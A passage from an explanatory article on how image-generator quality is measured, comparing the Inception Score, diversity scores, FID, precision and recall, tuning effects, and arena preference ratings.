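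|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversity (MS-SSIM of 0.25 or more) | 113 | 40 | 153 |
| High diversity (MS-SSIM below 0.25) | 186 | 661 | 847 |

Very low accuracy was much more common in the low-diversity classes (74%) than in the others (22%). Odena and colleagues concluded that GANs that drop modes are the most likely to produce poor images. Many researchers believed that GANs achieve good quality by giving up variety, but if that were the main pattern here, the repetitive classes should have been the recognisable ones.

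Odena and colleagues' result doesn't rule out a trade-off between quality and variety within one trained generator. They compared different classes, and the images of a class that is hard to learn can easily lack both. Guidance and truncation both trade one for the other, and a researcher can adjust them after training.

The table also shows that neither measure could replace the other. About 300 classes had almost no recognisable images, and 62% of those passed the diversity threshold.

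### Five failures against three scores

The table below assumes that researchers compare the diversity score with that of held-out images and report the critic's distances to both the training and test sets.

| Failure | Inception Score | Sample diversity score | Independent critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images look wrong | Detects it if the classifier becomes unsure; misses flaws that leave the label clear | Cannot separate it from a change in variety: noise raises the score and blur can lower it | Detects it as a large distance; cannot separate it from collapse |
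| Missing classes | Detects it if the classifier knows the classes; cannot separate it from unclear images | Mostly misses it; unsuitable for datasets with very different classes | Detects it as a large distance; cannot separate it from poor images |
| Within-class collapse | Mostly misses it | Detects severe cases; misses a generator with 100 different faces | Detects severe cases; cannot separate them from poor images |
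| Spreading beyond the real data | Misses it, and may reward it | Detects it as a score above the reference value; cannot separate it from added noise | Detects it as a large distance; cannot separate it from collapse |
| Memorisation | Misses it, and may reward it | Misses it unless the copied set is very small | Detects it as a gap between the two distances; misses rare copies and very large copied sets |

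Only the critic responds to all five, but in four of the rows its distance to the test set shows just that something is wrong. The other two scores help narrow down the cause.

### Choosing a model when the scores disagree

Suppose four runs of a face generator have these results:

| Run | Diversity (real faces: 0.621) | Critic's distance to test set | Distance to test set minus distance to training set |
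|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 12.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.62 | 13.0 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.59 | 13.5 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.62 | 11.0 | 6.0 |

Run A is better than run C on diversity and distance and no worse on the gap, so C can be dropped. Run D has the best distance and close to the right diversity, but its large gap suggests that it copies training photographs. That rules it out for most purposes, and certainly if those photographs are private.

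The choice between A and B depends on what the generator is for. Someone who needs artificial faces to train another model may prefer B for its variety, while someone who needs a few convincing portraits may prefer A. Retraining both from new random starts is worthwhile before choosing. If A's distance varies by more than 1.0 between repeats, the scores don't really conflict over A and B.

A weighted average of the columns would produce a winner, but the weights would mean little. The scale of the critic's distances depends on its design, so a new critic could double every distance and double that column's effective weight.

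### The Fréchet Inception Distance

Most researchers have preferred a score that does the weighing for them. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which dates from 2017, runs real and generated images through the Inception network and takes 2,048 features from each image. It then summarises each set by the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of its features:

FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr( Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½ )

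Here r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures how far apart the averages are. The second measures how differently the real and generated features vary, individually and together.

The formula gives the exact squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians (bell curves) when moving probability is weighted by the square of the distance moved. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) therefore describes FID as a convenient Gaussian stand-in for a Wasserstein distance between features. Unlike the independent critic, FID needs no training.

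Fedus and colleagues used the same formula in 2017 to score GANs on artificial data drawn from a bell curve. One number was enough there because the mean and covariance fully describe a bell curve, but the features of photographs have other properties too.

Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, explain why FID improved on the Inception Score. FID compares generated images with real ones, and it gets worse when a generator draws only one image per class. When they compared two sets of real photographs, FID rose sharply as they removed classes from one set. Between 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and repeated samples of the training images, FID averaged 5.19, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Replacing Inception with another ImageNet classifier gave nearly the same ranking of generators, with a rank correlation of 0.9. FID still failed to detect copying, as the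 memorised CIFAR-10 set later showed.

### How FID can hide a trade

With a single feature, the formula reduces to

FID = (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)²

where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the real data have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2:

| Generated data | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the wrong place | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Too little variety | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Too much variety | 0 | 3 | 1 |

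Three different faults have the same FID, so a generator could swap one for another without any change in its score.

This happens with real generators too. Yang and colleagues scored many ImageNet generators with the same software. They also report recall, which measures coverage, and precision, the share of generated images that pass a test of realism.

| Images | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
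| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| FlowAR-H | 1.68 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| VAR-d30 | 1.97 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BAR-L | 1.01 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

FlowAR-H has the same FID as real photographs. Its higher precision and lower recall suggest that its images are more typical than real photographs and cover less of the range found in them.

How much FID rewards quality or variety also depends on the dataset. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that FID follows precision more closely on two face datasets and recall more closely on ImageNet and two other varied collections. On the varied collections, FID can get worse if recall falls, even when individual images improve.

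*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Chen started with 512 small images of noise and adjusted them until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for held-out real photographs. Both values are high partly because 512 images are too few for a good estimate. Chen adjusted the images to exploit FID, so the test shows what FID can miss rather than what usually happens.

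But researchers have begun to train generators on FID directly. *AdvFD* (2026) uses a Fréchet distance as a training loss, as do Yang and colleagues. When they trained one generator to lower its FID, the score fell from 3.31 to 0.81, less than half the value for real photographs. Training the same generator on features from a newer network, SigLIP, produced better-looking images, with better-structured objects, but raised its FID to 7.71.

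### Precision and recall as two numbers

*CADMA* (2026) makes the general objection that when one model has a better FID than another, nobody can tell whether quality, variety or both improved. Precision and recall answer this by keeping the two apart. Researchers introduced them for generators in 2018, and the most common version, from 2019, works as follows:

1. Compute features for equal numbers of real and generated images.
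2. Around each real image, draw a sphere that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Together, the spheres mark out the region of real images.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside this region.
4. Draw spheres around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside those.

With k = 1 and four real points on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11, every real sphere has a radius of 1. Suppose a generator produces 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 5. The first three lie within real spheres and 5 does not, so precision is 3/4. The spheres around 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 have a radius of only 0.1 and contain no real points. The sphere around 5 extends to its nearest generated neighbour, 0.7, so it covers 0.7 to 9.3 and contains one of the four real points, 1. Recall is therefore 1/4.

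Without its one bad output, the 5, the generator's recall would be 0. Naeem, Oh and colleagues criticised precision and recall for this sensitivity to outliers in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020). They also found that the two scores can fail to detect when two distributions are identical, and proposed density and coverage as replacements.

Lucic and colleagues avoided the spheres by using pictures they could check, grey triangles on a plain background. A generated picture counted towards precision if it was close enough to some true triangle. For recall, they searched the generator's noise inputs for the best match to each test triangle and counted the close matches. Even on this simple task, many GANs had difficulty scoring well on both measures.

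In *Position* (2025), Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar tested six pairs of measures of this kind, including density and coverage, in 14 simple artificial situations where they knew how a good measure should behave. In one, the real data had two clusters, and the synthetic data had a single wide cluster that covered both. All six quality measures behaved properly, but all six diversity measures failed. No quality measure behaved properly in more than 9 of the 14 situations, and no diversity measure did in more than 7.

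They concluded that all current measures of fidelity and diversity are flawed, and that none can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. Density, for instance, should be close to 1 for a good generator but rose to about 200 in some bad cases. They advise researchers to choose measures that can detect the faults they care about, compute several, and check whether the conclusions agree.

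The results may not apply to photographs, because the tests use artificial clusters and two of the 14 concern faults found mainly in tables of data. Räisä and colleagues reply that a measure that fails in many simple situations is unlikely to work in complicated ones. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often the failures change the ranking of actual image generators. They also did not test FID, so their results do not show that one number is any better.

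Chen's alternative shows the direction of the error without relying on spheres. It reports a measure of the overall difference, a significance test, and a signed number for variety. The signed number compares the similarity among real images with the similarity among generated images. This is like reading a diversity score against its reference value, but with learned features. As Chen increased the guidance of two ImageNet generators, the sign changed from too much variety to too little, which FID cannot distinguish.

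### How tuning and luck affect a ranking

A better score may also come from a longer search for good settings. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each setting gives an FID anywhere between 30 and 130 with equal probability. The expected best FID from k settings is 30 + 100/(k + 1). A team that tries 4 settings can expect a best FID of 50, and a team that tries 49 can expect 32. The second team might report an 18-point improvement even though its method is no better.

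Lucic and colleagues measured this effect with seven kinds of GAN. They gave each the same network design and 100 random settings per dataset, then retrained the best version 50 times. Given a large enough search, most of the GANs reached similar FIDs, and a "bad" method with a large budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. They recommended reporting how the best FID depends on the number of settings tried. The mean results for four methods, with Fashion-MNIST standing for small grey pictures of clothing, were:

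| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN (weight clipping) | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |
| DRAGAN | 7.6 | 27.7 | 69.8 | 42.3 |

They found no evidence that any method consistently beat the non-saturating GAN. This seems too strong, since WGAN had a lower mean on all four datasets, though by only 0.1 on MNIST. The table better supports their more modest finding that the best method depends on the dataset, since WGAN-GP was far ahead on CelebA but far behind on MNIST.

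Fedus and colleagues tried 27 settings for every method, so that no method benefited from a larger search. The earlier comparison by Rosca and colleagues is less secure. For α-GAN, they also varied two reconstruction weights that a plain GAN doesn't have, trying four values of each. If they ran all the combinations, α-GAN had many more chances to produce a good result.

A generator's FID depends partly on luck, even when the settings stay the same. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained the same diffusion-type generator 25 times from different random starts and drew ten sets of images from each copy. The FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining changed the FID 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same copy, so the usual error bars, which reflect only the variation from drawing new images, are much too small. Larger models and longer training barely reduced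 the relative spread.

Dufour and colleagues advise treating any difference below about 1.3% as inconclusive. Yang and colleagues report FIDs of 1.17 for REPA-E and 1.16 for RAE-XL, a difference of 0.9%, so the order of these two generators is inconclusive by that rule. The threshold is arguably too low, because it equals one standard deviation for a single trained model. The difference between two such models has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 1.8%, so a researcher with one run of each method would need a gap of about 3.6% for 95% confidence.

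### What image-model papers report now

Papers on ImageNet generators still use FID as their main score, often alongside the Inception Score, precision and recall. Papers on text-to-image systems now mostly use other tests. *i1* (2026) uses five benchmarks that it describes as common in recent technical reports, and neither FID nor the Inception Score is among them.

Most of these benchmarks check whether an image matches its prompt. As *Normalizing Trajectory Models* (2026) explains, GenEval uses an object detector to check whether images meet short requests, such as a certain number of objects in certain colours. DPG-Bench has a model answer questions about images made from paragraph-length descriptions. Earlier studies found that GenEval may not match human judgement, so *i1* reports it only for completeness.

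The other main measure is human preference. On public websites called arenas, people see two images made from the same prompt by unnamed systems and vote for the better one. The votes become Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. On the usual scale, a system that leads by d points should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that its best model leads the previous best open model by 19.5 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes between the two. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) reports a gain of 93 points for image editing, or about 63% of votes against the earlier version. It also gives results on a benchmark with five categories, including aesthetics and real-world fidelity. An automatic judge trained on more than 130,000 examples labelled by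 professional artists scores the benchmark.

Researchers now use arena ratings as the standard for checking other tests. *GenOlympiad* (2026), a benchmark for the newest systems, including GPT-Image 2.5, compares its scores with arena ratings. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls arena rankings the de facto gold standard for overall comparison, but notes that they are too slow to guide development because every data point needs a human vote.

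Arena votes also miss most of what the diversity score and the critic were meant to detect. A voter sees one image from each system, so they can't tell whether a system returns almost the same picture every time people enter a given prompt. They also can't tell whether an image copies a training photograph.

Diversity measures are still used mainly in research where collapse is an obvious danger, such as fine-tuning a generator to score highly on a model of human preferences. According to *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), researchers in this area commonly report the average distance between pairs of images, measured with LPIPS or the newer DreamSim. LPIPS mainly captures differences in colour and texture, while DreamSim also captures differences in layout, pose and content.

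### The reply from defenders of one number

Someone who has to choose one model to release, or decide when to stop a training run, needs a single ranking. With a table of scores, they still have to decide how much each score counts, and researchers have more freedom to choose a flattering result. If two methods are equally good and a paper reports five unrelated scores, its own method will win on at least one of them 97% of the time. If everyone agrees on one number beforehand, researchers can't pick whichever score favors their method.

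Defenders can also use the findings of Räisä and colleagues to argue that, if the separate measures of quality and variety are unreliable, reporting two of them may only seem to diagnose a model's faults. FID at least has a long record, and Dufour and colleagues, despite their criticisms, attribute its dominance partly to a decade of comparable numbers. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) defends automatic measures as a reproducible baseline where large human studies are impractical.

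Rankings by one number can also be quite stable. *Random-Bridges as Stochastic Transports for Generative Models* (2025) finds that the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the same features as FID without assuming they follow a bell curve, ranked every generator in the same order. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) ran its own blind votes and got the same ranking as a public arena, with a correlation of 0.986 between the ratings. Such agreement shows that a measurement is repeatable, but not that it covers variety or copying, since voters in both arenas answer the same question and both distances use the same features.

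A better single number is also possible. For each of six networks, Yang and colleagues divide the Fréchet distance of the generated images by that of real validation photographs, then average the six ratios, so real photographs score exactly 1. One of their generators has an FID of 0.77, well below the 1.68 of real photographs, but an average ratio of 1.89. The ratio is more believable, because people in their preference test chose real photographs over this generator's images more often than not. Even 1.89 may make the generator look better than it is, because the researchers had trained it on three of the six networks.

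Like FID, the ratio combines quality and variety and does not test for copying. Yang and colleagues do not offer it as a replacement for human evaluation, but it could reasonably be used to rank generators that have already passed separate checks for collapse and memorisation.
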